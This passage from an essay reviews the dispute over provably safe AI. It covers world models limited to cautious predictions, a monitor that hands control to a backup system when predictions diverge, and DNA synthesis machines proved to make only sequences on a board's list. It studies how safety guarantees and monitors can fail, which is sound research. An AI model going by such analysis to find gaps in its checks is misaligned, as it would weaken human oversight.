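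Defenders reply that a world model can be useful without being exact. It may be enough to know that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. A model limited to cautious predictions like this can support a valid proof as long as the predictions are true. Defenders also propose a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a simpler backup system when the two diverge. The proof then has to show only that the backup could still recover over the next few steps.

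Hatfield-Dodds considers monitoring an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That seems too harsh, because a proof that a chemical plant is safe as long as its valves close within a second is useful, and so is a sensor that checks the valves. The combination works if the sensor detects trouble early enough for the backup to prevent harm. That may be realistic for a power grid, but it is much less so for a virus that has already left the laboratory.

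DNA synthesis machines, which build DNA to order, became the main example in this dispute. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that each sequence is harmless to people, which he says would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Defenders say he misread the proposal, in which a safety board would list the permitted sequences and the theorem would be that the machine makes nothing else.

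The reading "makes only sequences on this list" is mostly about software, and checking it requires comparing strings of letters. People could prove it today for the program that controls the machine, though they would still have to stop anyone from bypassing that program or tampering with the hardware. The reading "makes nothing harmful" is about human bodies. The list replaces it with the judgement of the board, which can make mistakes that no proof about the machine will reveal.

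Some of the remaining disagreement is about how much of the world can be specified as easily as a list of sequences. Defenders accept that chatbots are a poor fit, because nobody can formally define a safe conversation, and they suggest electrical grids and supply chains instead. The essay on abstraction boundaries proposes redesigning parts of the world to make proofs easier, with fully automated factories whose layout and machinery are simple enough to reason about. The author notes that even there, specifying the product isn't enough. A factory could be proved to make exactly the right product and still poison its neighbours, unless the specification also covers what may pass through the walls.
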